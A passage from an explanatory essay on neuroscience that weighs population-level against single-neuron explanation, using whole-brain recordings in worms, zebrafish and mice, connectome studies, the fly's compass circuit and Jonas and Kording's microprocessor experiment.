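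The worm also offers a better test of whether a trajectory depends on the choice of neurons. Gao and colleagues could only discard some of the neurons they had recorded in monkeys, whereas the worm researchers added nearly all the missing ones. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* extended the recordings from the head to the entire nervous system in five animals, and it describes the resulting low-dimensional dynamics as strikingly similar to those in the head alone. The added cells differ as a group from those in the head, because they sit in other parts of the body and many of them drive muscles. Still, a worm has a small repertoire of movements, which would keep the dimensionality low in almost any circuit.

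Complete recording has also encouraged work on single cells. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that MIT researchers recorded activity across the worm's brain and fitted a mathematical model to each neuron separately, producing an atlas of how most of the brain's cells encode behaviors such as movement and feeding. Their paper, *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), calls the equivalent task in mammals not yet tractable because the cell types involved are so numerous and widely spread.

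Eleven years after the first nearly complete recordings, worm researchers still use population analyses alongside the single-cell atlas. For example, Rusu, Cecere and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for analyzing global Caenorhabditis elegans neural activity*, study whole-brain recordings of worms in terms of network dimensionality and hyperbolic geometry.

### Most of a fish's brain

The larval zebrafish is transparent and has roughly 100,000 neurons, of which researchers can record about 80 percent, according to Blevins and colleagues. In one study they describe, neurons all over the brain helped turn a visual stimulus into a movement. The activity then converged on small clusters of hindbrain cells, which sent out the motor commands. In another study, researchers used light to activate particular regions of the optic tectum, a visual center, and triggered either an approach or an escape.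 They also identified several classes of neurons that carry signals from the tectum to the hindbrain.

Processing in the fish therefore looks distributed in the middle stages and specific near the output. Blevins and colleagues add that most whole-brain work is descriptive, linking neurons to stimuli but seldom offering a testable account of how the processing drives behavior.

*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used these fish to examine what a small sample reveals about a whole brain. The researchers recorded about 2,000 spots per fish, ten times a second, while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. Each spot probably covers several neighboring neurons with correlated activity, so the recordings span the brain but don't separate every cell. When the researchers drew random subsets of spots, the participation ratio rose with subset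 size and then leveled off.

Activity with different shapes can have the same participation ratio. Variances of 7, 7 and 1 along three directions give a ratio of 225/99, or 2.27, and so do variances of 9, 3 and 3. Wang and colleagues therefore compared all the eigenvalues from each subset, ordered from largest to smallest and plotted against rank divided by the number of spots. The curves from small and large subsets nearly coincided. In this respect, a random sample of the fish's brain resembles the entire brain, which is close to what xcorr meant by a holographic brain.

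Zhao and colleagues found that a randomly connected network could match the dimensionality measured in reaching monkeys. But the random network that Wang and colleagues simulated did not reproduce the matching curves, and neither did a model of independent noise or one in which a few slowly varying factors drive every neuron. So the full list of eigenvalues can rule out models that the participation ratio can't.

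The paper's reviewers were cautious about what the pattern means, warning in the published exchange that simple models with little connection to computation have explained most supposedly special statistical patterns in neural activity. Wang and colleagues responded by testing one such model, which failed to explain the pattern, but other simple models remain to be tested.

### The dispute over a million neurons

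Recordings in the mouse are far from complete. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged about a million neurons across the cortex, or around 1 percent of the 100 million in the mouse's brain. A few years earlier, recordings of 10,000 neurons had seemed large. The mice were free to run on a treadmill or groom themselves.

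Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, all related to behavior. The other half was spread over more and more dimensions as the researchers included more neurons. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports that these ran into the thousands, and that more than 90 percent of the dimensions with a reliable signal had no link to the mice's movements or to sensory input. Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, suggested that earlier views of dimensionality may have arisen because researchers couldn't record enough neurons. He doesn't know what the extra activity is for, though he mentions internal states such as hunger or motivation.

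Vaziri's suggestion is a version of the recording-limits argument, but it concerns only the claim that population activity is simple. The extra patterns are fine-grained and extend across the cortex, so an experimenter studying one neuron, or a few hundred in one place, would miss them. If Manley and colleagues are right, small recordings led neuroscientists to describe populations too simply, and they need a population description with more dimensions.

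Researchers disagree about whether the number of dimensions grows without limit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 reliably measured dimensions in the worm, hundreds in zebrafish and, by extrapolation, 10,000 to a million in mice. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count dimensions. Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which divides the neurons into two groups, looks for patterns that the groups share, and checks them on moments not used to find them. Any pattern that passes the check counts as a dimension, even if it is very faint. The participation ratio weights each dimension by its variance, so faint ones have little effect on it.

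An invented example shows how much the two counts can differ. Suppose 16 dimensions share half the variance equally and 5,000 faint ones share the other half equally. The participation ratio is 1 / (0.25/16 + 0.25/5,000), or about 63.8. If a larger recording revealed 50,000 faint dimensions instead, the participation ratio would rise only to 63.98, while a count of reliable dimensions would rise about tenfold. Two laboratories that agreed on every eigenvalue could therefore report opposite results because they used different measures.

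Wang and colleagues note that Manley and colleagues' own PCA estimate of dimensionality leveled off in the real data. They also suggest that the choice of neurons affects the result. If an experimenter starts with neurons that behave alike and gradually widens the sample to include others, dimensionality can seem to grow without limit because each addition brings in new kinds of activity. With random samples from the same brain, it would level off.

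More recent work favors a ceiling on the number of dimensions, even by the generous count. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* applied SVCA to published recordings from head-fixed mice and found that the number of reliable dimensions at first grew in proportion to the number of neurons, then saturated. Because saturation came only at large numbers of neurons, there could still be thousands of dimensions.

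| Animal | Share of neurons recorded | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Nearly all those in the brain | Three components hold about 65 percent of the variation; about 30 reliable dimensions |
| Larval zebrafish | Up to about 80 percent | Participation ratio levels off; hundreds of reliable dimensions |
| Mouse cortex | A million neurons, about 1 percent of the brain | Sixteen dimensions hold half the variance; thousands of faint ones, with a disputed ceiling |

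In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) asked what limits dimensionality. They used 26 recording sessions from the visual cortex of mice, with 125 to 520 neurons in each, and extrapolated to 10,000 neurons. The extrapolated participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, leveled off by a few thousand neurons. To check the method, they predicted the dimensionality of calcium-imaging recordings of 10,000 or more neurons in the frontal cortex from random subsets of 275 neurons. On average, the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction.

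The ceiling depends on the average squared correlation, so it reflects both the average correlation and the spread. If half the pairs have a correlation of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, the average is zero, but the ceiling is the same as if every pair had a correlation of 0.1. In the mice, the spread affected the ceiling far more than the average did. Dahmen and colleagues attribute this spread to strong connections within the local network.

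They also simulated a network with weaker connections. In small samples, its dimensionality grew much as that of the strongly connected network did, and the two diverged only in larger samples. A simple plot of dimensionality against sample size may therefore not reveal which kind of network produced the data, but an analyst can predict the ceiling from a few hundred neurons with the right formula. The researchers also examined connection measurements from more than 32,000 pairs of neurons and found that the small wiring patterns implicated by their theory are common in both mice and humans.

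This account explains a property of the population by the statistics of connections among pairs and triplets of neurons, without referring to individual cells. It therefore does not fit neatly into either the Sherringtonian or the Hopfieldian view.

### A worm's wiring against its signals

Researchers have had the worm's connectome for longer than any other animal's. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well it predicts how signals travel. They used light to activate single neurons in immobilized worms, one every 30 seconds, while recording the others' responses. Over 113 worms, they recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 pairs, 66 percent of all those possible.

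Only 1,310 pairs of neurons, about 6 percent, passed a strict test for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through intermediate cells. Pairs joined by a synapse were more likely to pass, but a large fraction of them met an equally strict test for having no functional connection.

A signal can take many routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to compare the map fairly with the measurements. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome and their signs, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have done better. When they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding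 any connections to the map, the agreement improved but remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, signaling molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the connectome predicts that the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB should not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in mutants with defective neuropeptide release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. Peptides can also reverse the expected sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but the peptides it releases make it excite AIY instead.

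This experiment has its own limits. The worms carried so many added genes that they moved at a fraction of the normal speed, and many pairs of neurons passed neither test. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Randi and colleagues note that drifting peptides may work especially well in a tiny animal, so the worm's connectome may be a worse guide to its signals than a mouse's would be. But a static map of a mouse's brain would also leave out the changes that learning can make to its synapses.

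The account that outperformed the connectome was also built from single cells, so the connectome's failure does not support population-level explanation. Randi and colleagues used their measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. These predictions were more accurate than those from the synapse counts or the simulation, and they improved markedly when the researchers drove a specific set of six neurons instead of all of them. This improvement would not be expected if every neuron mattered equally little.

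Other researchers have since tried to derive the worm's population states from a small circuit of identified neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Without any input, the model settles into a state where the forward neurons are more active than the reversal neurons. That state describes the whole group, but in the model it follows from the properties of identified cells.

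### What a connectome leaves undetermined

Even without neuropeptides, a wiring diagram would not determine a network's activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarizes theoretical work showing that one diagram usually allows many patterns of activity, and that recording a small subset of the neurons can identify which one occurs.

A simple network shows why. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons receives a connection of the same strength from every neuron, itself included, so that its input is the average activity of the whole network. The connectome gives all million connections. But each neuron also has a gain, the amount by which it multiplies its input, which an electron microscope can't measure. At each step,

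activity of neuron *i* = (gain of neuron *i*) × (average activity at the previous step).

Each step therefore multiplies the average activity by the average gain. If the average gain is 1, the network holds its activity indefinitely and could serve as a memory. If the wiring is the same but the average gain is 0.9, less than 35 percent of the activity remains after ten steps.

Suppose an experimenter now records one neuron. If its activity falls by 10 percent at each step, the average gain must be 0.9, and the activity of the other 999 neurons must be falling at the same rate. One recording is therefore enough to determine the time course of the entire network. But the individual gains of the other neurons are still unknown, so the experimenter can't tell how strongly each of them responds or which neuron contributes most.

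A single neuron is enough here because the network's activity has one dimension. If the network carried several independent signals, each with its own time course, the experimenter would need to record more neurons. How many would depend much more on the number of signals than on the size of the network. The wiring diagram limits what the network could be doing, and because the activity is low-dimensional, recordings from a few neurons are enough to determine the rest. Partial recording is therefore less of a handicap than the recording-limits argument implies, provided that somebody has mapped the wiring.

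The approach has worked best in the fly's visual system, for which researchers have a connectome that shows individual synapses. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built networks constrained by that wiring. According to *Pretraining*, such networks accurately predict neural responses across dozens of experimental conditions with only a handful of free parameters. One likely reason the approach has worked much better in the fly than in the worm is that the fly's visual system repeats the same cell types across its field of view, so a few parameters cover many cells, whereas most of the worm's neuron types consist of only a pair. Responding to images is also a better-defined task than everything a worm's head does.

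For mammals, the corresponding data come from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. According to the *Pretraining* paper, the data set covers the activity, position and connections of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, or about one in 8,000 of the neurons in the brain. Researchers have used it to set the starting connections of artificial networks, which then did better on decision-making tasks than networks without those starting connections. This is evidence that cortical wiring is useful for such tasks, but it doesn't yet explain anything the mouse did. Most of the inputs to the 12,000 neurons come from cells outside the data set, so many causes of their activity are still missing.

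### The fly's compass

The circuit that tracks which direction a fly is facing is the hardest case for choosing between the two views. Deep in the fly's brain, compass neurons form a ring, with each neuron covering one segment. One patch of neighboring neurons is active at a time, and it moves around the ring as the fly turns. This continues in darkness, although the patch gradually drifts. The population's activity lies on a circle, and its position on the circle gives the heading.

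Researchers have also identified the cells responsible. The compass neurons excite two other sets of neurons, which send signals back to the ring. One set's signals are shifted slightly clockwise and the other's slightly counterclockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and moves the patch around the ring. Inhibitory cells keep a second patch from forming.

Four neurons are enough to show how such wiring produces the circle. Suppose they prefer headings of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the strength of each connection is half the cosine of the difference between the two preferred headings. Each neuron then excites itself, inhibits the one opposite and has no effect on its neighbors. Each also receives a constant input of 20. If the fly faces 30 degrees and the neurons fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes per second, the total input to the first neuron is 20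 + 0.5 × 28.7 − 0.5 × 11.3 = 28.7, which matches its firing rate. The same is true of the other three, so the pattern sustains itself with no outside signal about the heading.

The same holds for any heading, because the input to a neuron that prefers the angle θ is always

20 + X cos θ + Y sin θ,

where X is half the difference between the first and third neurons' rates, and Y is half the difference between the second and fourth. However many neurons the ring contains, wiring of this form reduces their mutual influence to two numbers, and the angle of the point (X, Y) is the heading. If all the connections were offset by 10 degrees, the pattern for 30 degrees would come back as the pattern for 40, then 50, and so on, which is the job of the shifted cells. (A real circuit also needs some way to fix the height of the patch, which this one lacks.)

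In this case the manifold and the circuit are two ways of writing down the same equations. A Sherringtonian can point out that the connections produce the circle, and that only the circuit shows which cells to silence to make the compass lag on left turns. A Hopfieldian can reply that the circle is what makes the circuit a compass. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues describe a ring-shaped code for head direction in mice too, although the mouse neurons don't sit in a ring and the mouse brain is built quite differently from the fly's. An explanation at the level of the circle therefore applies to both animals, unlike a list of fly cells.

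The order of discovery also counts against the recording-limits argument. Theorists proposed rings of this kind in the 1990s to explain cells in rats that signal head direction, long before anyone saw a patch of activity move around a fly's brain. Their population-level theory anticipated a circuit that the nearly complete wiring diagram later confirmed.

The wiring diagram supplies details that the theory left open. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) used reconstructed wiring to predict which features of a scene help a fly find its way. But Randi and colleagues cite the fly's compass as a case in which experience changes the connections, and a connectome made from one dead fly can't show the changes that happened in another.

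### Which predictions held

Population-level explanation has not declined so far in animals with few recording limits, contrary to the simplest prediction. Worm researchers still describe trajectories of population activity, and zebrafish researchers have developed new theories of them. Better recording has also produced population-level findings that weren't possible before. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) gives the example of replay, in which neurons in the hippocampus run through an animal's past experience forward or backward. Replay depends on the relative timing of many cells, so nobody could have seen it by recording them one after another. The same review notes that researchers could in principle have made some other population findings that way.

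Habit could explain why Kato and colleagues plotted a trajectory, since researchers trained on small recordings may have brought their tools with them to the worm. It doesn't explain why the same trajectory appeared in all five worms, or why it persisted when the rest of the nervous system was included. The worm's small behavioral repertoire might explain that, but then the cause is the animal's behavior rather than the equipment.

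The argument's prediction that the identity of neurons would become more important held up better. With nearly all the cells in view, researchers made atlases of single neurons, found six that drive much of the worm's activity, and traced the compass to particular cell types. Barack and Krakauer can still place these facts at the second level of explanation, but the facts are harder to treat as optional when including them makes a model work markedly better.

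The argument was also partly right that small samples would be misleading. In mice, they missed thousands of dimensions of neural activity, though the total number may have a limit. The strongest patterns were not artifacts of small samples, since 16 dimensions related to behavior still account for half the variance in a recording of a million neurons.

A complete wiring diagram has not yet made population-level explanation unnecessary. The fly's visual system is the most encouraging example for a Sherringtonian, and the worm is the most discouraging. The best reply from those who blame recording limits is that the limits still apply even to the worm, since no one has measured every neuron's voltage, every connection's strength and every drifting peptide in a freely moving animal. But this reply makes the argument difficult to test in any nervous system, because some measurement will always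 be missing. A microprocessor avoids this problem, because its wiring map is complete and it has no hidden chemistry or unrecorded parts. The reply also leaves the original question about cognition mostly unanswered, because the animals with nearly complete recordings do little that resembles the decisions and rules that monkeys learn.

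## The microprocessor experiment and the replies to it

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. They simulated the chip while it started up video games, recorded every transistor, and applied standard neuroscience analyses to the recordings. Engineers know how this chip works, so the researchers could compare each result with the ground truth, a correct account of the system that doesn't depend on the method being tested.

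Neuroscientists have no ground truth for brains. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that they therefore can't check their algorithms without the right data, or judge the data without algorithms they have checked. The microprocessor study challenged the popular belief that neuroscience is mainly short of data. The recording-limits argument partly shares that belief, since it assumes that complete recordings would remove the reason for preferring population-level explanation.

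A 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, "Can a biologist fix a radio?", inspired Jonas and Kording's 2017 study. As they retell it, biologists who wanted to understand radios would obtain many identical ones, shoot them at short range with metal particles, and try to match the damaged components to the faults. Lazebnik thought that people understand a system when they can fix it. A radio is much simpler than a nervous system, though, so Jonas and Kording looked for a more complex system. Others had already imagined neuroscientists studying a computer, and *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes the 2017 study as putting into practice an earlier thought experiment by Brown.

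### How the chip works

The chip is the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 stripped the casing from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the circuits. They identified 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and inferred another 1,018 of a different type that the photographs didn't show. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and called these games the chip's behaviors.

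The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. It keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, small stores that hold one byte (eight bits) each. The arithmetic unit adds numbers with a row of one-bit adders. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors acting as switches.

A one-bit adder takes one bit from each number, plus any carry from the column to its right, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. To add 3 (011 in binary) and 1 (001), the adder for the rightmost column receives 1 and 1, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The next receives 1, 0 and the carry, and also gives 0 and carries 1. The last receives 0, 0 and the carry, and gives 1. The answer is 100, which is 4.

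Someone who knows this can predict what the chip will do with any two numbers it can hold, without knowing what any transistor is doing. Many electrical engineering students could also design the adder in several other ways. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would lead toward this kind of description.

### Wiring and lesions

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm they had written earlier that sorts neurons into types by which other neurons they connect to and how far away those are. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, and it found several groups of transistors. One group holds information from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others mostly invert signals, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another controls the transfer of data between the registers and a set of shared wires.

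These groups correspond to real functions, so the method was partly right. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups mix local and global features of the circuit. Knowing them does little to explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

The chip's wiring diagram, unlike an animal's, comes with the exact response of every unit. It therefore determines everything the chip will do with a given program, and Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip perfectly. They call the diagram the crucial first step that made the simulation possible, but simulating the chip did not show them that it has adders.

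The lesion experiment copied a classic method that links a brain region to an ability by finding what an animal can't do without that region. The researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
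| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A neuroscientist might conclude that the 186 transistors that each matter to only one game are "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that just one of the games happened to need while starting up.

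Testing only a few games makes it likely that a transistor will wrongly appear specific to one of them. Suppose a third of all games use a certain circuit at startup, and the experimenter picks three games at random. The chance that exactly one of the three uses the circuit is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)², or 44 percent. With ten games, the chance that exactly one uses it is only 9 percent. Whether a transistor appears specific to Donkey Kong therefore depends heavily on which other games were in the study. The same worry applies to a cortical area that seems specific to faces after a comparison with only a few other kinds of picture.

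In the 2016 preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. They changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published version. A lesion can show that a part is necessary under the test conditions, but not what the part does.

### The activity of transistors and regions

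To imitate recordings of single neurons, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. The resulting spike trains looked surprisingly like those of neurons. The researchers then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently drawn, as a physiologist might plot a visual neuron's rate against the brightness of a spot of light. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting it.

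Jonas and Kording suspect the transistors' tuning to brightness came from differences between stages of the game. Suppose a game shows a dark screen first and a bright one later, and a transistor helps count the enemies, which appear only in the bright stage. If the transistor switches on 5 times per 100 time steps in the dark stage and 20 times in the bright one, its tuning curve rises steeply with brightness. A longer recording would make the curve more precise but just as misleading about what the transistor does.

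Jonas and Kording also studied groups of 64 transistors, recording which ones spiked in each short time bin. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but when the researchers shuffled the data to break the links between transistors, the number of spikes per bin followed a very different distribution. Weak correlations add up across a group. If 64 units each have a variance of 1 and are independent, the variance of their total is 64. With a correlation of 0.02 between every pair, the variance is 64 × (1 + 63 × 0.02), or about 145.

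Neuroscientists have found weak pairwise correlations combined with strong group effects in real neurons, and they often hope to learn from this combination how the neurons interact. The chip's units produce very similar statistics, even though they interact in a very simple way.

The next analysis imitated methods that can't separate individual cells, including fMRI and electrodes that record many nearby cells at once. The researchers averaged transistor activity over five areas of the chip. Each area had its own rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportions found in brains. Some neuroscientists take those proportions as a sign that the brain tunes itself to a state between order and disorder, an explanation that is hard to apply to a microprocessor.

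Jonas and Kording consider the rhythms a by-product of the computation. A program that repeats a loop every 50 time steps will make activity rise and fall every 50 steps in any area the loop uses, though the rhythm has no function in the chip. Even so, they had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.

They also used these regional averages to test Granger causality, a method that looks for influence between regions. The method compares two predictions of a region Y, one from Y's own past and one from the past of both X and Y. A common measure is

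influence of X on Y = ln(error variance without X / error variance with X).

If adding X cuts the error variance from 4 to 3, the measure is ln(4/3), or 0.29. If X doesn't help, the measure is zero. On the chip, the method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic), and that the decoder influences a set of bits that record the chip's status. But it also wrongly showed the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, communicating during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. An investigator who didn't already know how the chip works couldn't have told which of the reported influences were real.

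### A population analysis of every transistor

Of Jonas and Kording's analyses, the one that used every transistor at once bears most directly on the Hopfieldian view. They applied non-negative matrix factorization, a relative of PCA in which no component or weight can be negative, to 100,000 time steps of each game. The method approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared time courses, in this case six. For each game, the six time courses and their weights contain about 621,000 values, while the full recording contains 351 million, more than 500 times as many.

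They then compared the six time courses with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third matched the signal that shows whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. When neuroscientists find a component that tracks a variable of interest, they usually take it as a sign that the variable matters to how the brain works.

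The chip does have a two-phase clock, and it does read and write, but the clock ticks the same way whatever program is running, and knowing about it does not explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording also chose the number of components, six, by hand after seeing that it gave the most interpretable results. Of the 150 pairs of a component and a known signal, they displayed the matches that were easiest to interpret.

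The clock stands out because it drives activity all over the chip, but a tiny difference in activity can determine what happens next. On the 6502, one form of the add instruction is the byte 01101001, and the corresponding subtract instruction is 11101001, which differs by one bit. The chip's state when one byte arrives from memory is almost the same point in a state space with 3,510 axes as its state when the other arrives, yet the two lead to different results. A method that looks for the patterns accounting for most of the activity is unlikely to pick out that bit.

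### Complete data without an explanation

Most of the limits cited in the recording-limits argument don't apply to the chip. The recording has no noise and covers every transistor that the researchers analyzed, and the wiring map is complete. If recording limits were the only obstacle to single-unit explanation, single-unit methods should have worked on the chip. Instead, the tuning curves and lesions singled out individual transistors but suggested the wrong roles for them.

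The population analysis gives some support to the premise that neuroscientists would have favored population summaries however the brain worked, because it produced a tidy summary of a machine that nobody would explain by smooth movement through a low-dimensional space. But a shortage of data can't have caused this result. The method produces shared components wherever activity is shared, and activity in the chip is shared mainly because everything follows one clock. Researchers with perfect recordings could therefore still arrive at a misleading population picture.

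The account of the chip that engineers accept doesn't fit neatly into either the Sherringtonian or the Hopfieldian view. A register consists of particular transistors with particular connections, which is how a Sherringtonian would explain it. But the account mostly ignores individual transistors, as Jonas and Kording point out, and it would still hold if the same register were built from different ones. That sounds more like the Hopfieldian view, which treats wiring as secondary. A Hopfieldian could add that the chip moves from state to state according to rules. But the states that matter are exact patterns of bits in named locations, and the trajectory that dimension reduction recovered does not contain them.

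### Is a chip too different from a brain?

The most common objection is that we can learn little about brains from the study because a chip is so unlike one. People designed the 6502, a clock synchronizes its parts, and it runs the same program identically every time. Jonas and Kording agree that the differences are large and that we should be skeptical about generalizing from processors to brains. They add that neurons have vastly more inputs than transistors, that evolution differs from a design team, and that brains are far more redundant.

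They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is small, and researchers can run any experiment they can think of on a simulation of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

For lesions and tuning curves, this reply seems right, because hidden common causes are a problem in real neurons too. It is less convincing for population methods, which work best when activity is spread over many similar neurons. The 6502 does not meet that condition, since 44 percent of its transistors are individually indispensable and one bit can turn an addition into a subtraction. By contrast, when researchers silenced one hemisphere of a mouse's premotor cortex, its preparatory activity soon recovered. A method that relies on shared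 activity therefore has a better chance of working there than in a chip.

But nothing in the results showed that the method was unsuited to the chip. The six components looked as reasonable as those from a real brain. Researchers would need other evidence to know that the method suits a brain area. Experiments such as the brain-computer interface studies of learning provide that evidence, but the chip study included nothing comparable.

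In NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster contrasts the microprocessor experiment with a study of larval zebrafish. Vladimirov and colleagues imaged nearly all of a fish's neurons while it swam to hold its position against an apparent current, then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells whose activity was related to swimming. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Benster takes this to show that damage to a brain tends to change behavior subtly, whereas a computer either runs or crashes.

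Part of that contrast may come from how Jonas and Kording measured the effects of their lesions. They recorded only whether the first frame of a game appeared. A transistor whose loss made the picture slightly wrong, or caused scoring errors later in the game, would have counted as harmless. If Vladimirov and colleagues had recorded only whether each fish could swim at all, their results would also have been much cruder.

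Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, argues against population models by comparing brains with computers, though he sees no direct resemblance between the two. A computer's features depend on each transistor's unique connections, so engineers never explain a feature with equations that treat transistors as interchangeable, though they do use such equations for heat and electrical noise. Coward argues that cognition likewise depends on each neuron's unique connections. Models that treat neurons as identical have succeeded with seizures, anesthesia and brain rhythms, which are more like heat than computation.

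This is a reasonable criticism of models that treat the neurons in a group as copies of one another. It applies less to most population work in neuroscience, because state-space analysis gives each neuron its own axis and weight. Also, if cortical function depended on each connection as strictly as a chip's does, the death of a few cells should be disastrous.

A bolder version of the objection is that the brain isn't a computer at all. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* raises this possibility and suggests that large brain projects may be wrong in their basic concept as well as their methods. If the brain isn't a computer, the 6502 is a strange test case, but that wouldn't help either side in the dispute about recording limits, since Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians both treat cognition as computation.

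### Better methods and richer behavior

Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording used the methods badly, and they concede much of this. They describe the study as a check on the "naïve use" of various approaches, and admit that the methods are the classic ones that students learn. Their matrix factorization could detect only linear relationships, although transistors respond non-linearly, and it didn't look for a hierarchy. They simulated only the startup of each game, so many parts of the computation were missing from the data. They couldn't play the games because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

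In an online question-and-answer session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), Jonas said that some critics had told him and Kording that their microprocessor paper merely showed they were bad experimentalists. He also said that many neuroscientists agreed with the paper's criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

The best reply for Jonas and Kording is that neuroscientists often use these methods in the same way. Kording had no objection to measuring tuning curves or calculating Granger causality, but he objected to thousands of laboratories doing so in slightly different settings before anyone understood what the results meant. He also claimed that every experimentalist he had talked to about the statistical connections between brain areas wanted to interpret them as causes, while the statisticians knew not to.

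That reply defends the study as a criticism of common practice, but it doesn't show that every method would fail on the chip. The study didn't test many of the analyses that support population-level explanation. For example, nobody tested whether a shared state inferred from some transistors would predict the others on a new run better than their average activity does. That test would mean little on a deterministic chip, because repeating a run produces the same activity.

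Starting up a game is also a short, simple task, and Gao and colleagues showed that such tasks tend to make population activity look simple in almost any system. A better test would have run many different programs on the chip, which would also have shown that the supposed Donkey Kong transistors were not specific to that game.

Benster suggests adding stimulation experiments. A researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and see how it responds, then do the same with a handful of connected transistors to discover the logic gates, and then move on to an adder. Controlling each module's inputs and observing its outputs would let the researcher describe what it does, and the wiring map would show how the modules fit together.

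This would work well for a module that someone had already isolated. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so there are only eight cases to check. An adder for two bytes and a carry has 17 input bits and so 131,072 cases, which a simulator could easily go through. Finding where a module begins and ends is harder. There are about 10⁵² ways to choose 20 transistors from 3,510. The wiring rules out nearly all of them, since the parts of a gate must connect to each other, but the researcher would still have to decide which connected groups count as units. Benster acknowledges that this is the difficulty for the brain, where we don't know what the modules are or whether they form a hierarchy.

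### The program outside the chip

A game's instructions are stored on a cartridge and reach the processor one byte at a time, so the chip's wiring diagram mostly lacks what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) centers its criticism on this point, arguing that disabling a transistor to see what happens to Donkey Kong confuses hardware with software. Because the 6502 is a general-purpose computer, a fair lesion study would test its general abilities, such as adding, comparing, and storing and retrieving numbers.

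A reader's comment on the post describes an ordinary computer simulating a network of neurons that recognizes cats. The computer uses the same few circuits to calculate each simulated neuron in turn, so breaking one transistor could affect all of them. In an animal, that would be more like deleting a gene from every cell than removing one neuron.

SelfAwarePatterns argues that brains don't have a comparable software layer. Neurons are roughly a million times slower than transistors, so evolution would have had to build much of the brain's function directly into its structure, as an engineer would with very slow components. Neurological cases seem to support this, since damage to a particular region often removes a particular ability. On the chip, by contrast, nearly 90 percent of the lesions either stopped every game or stopped none.

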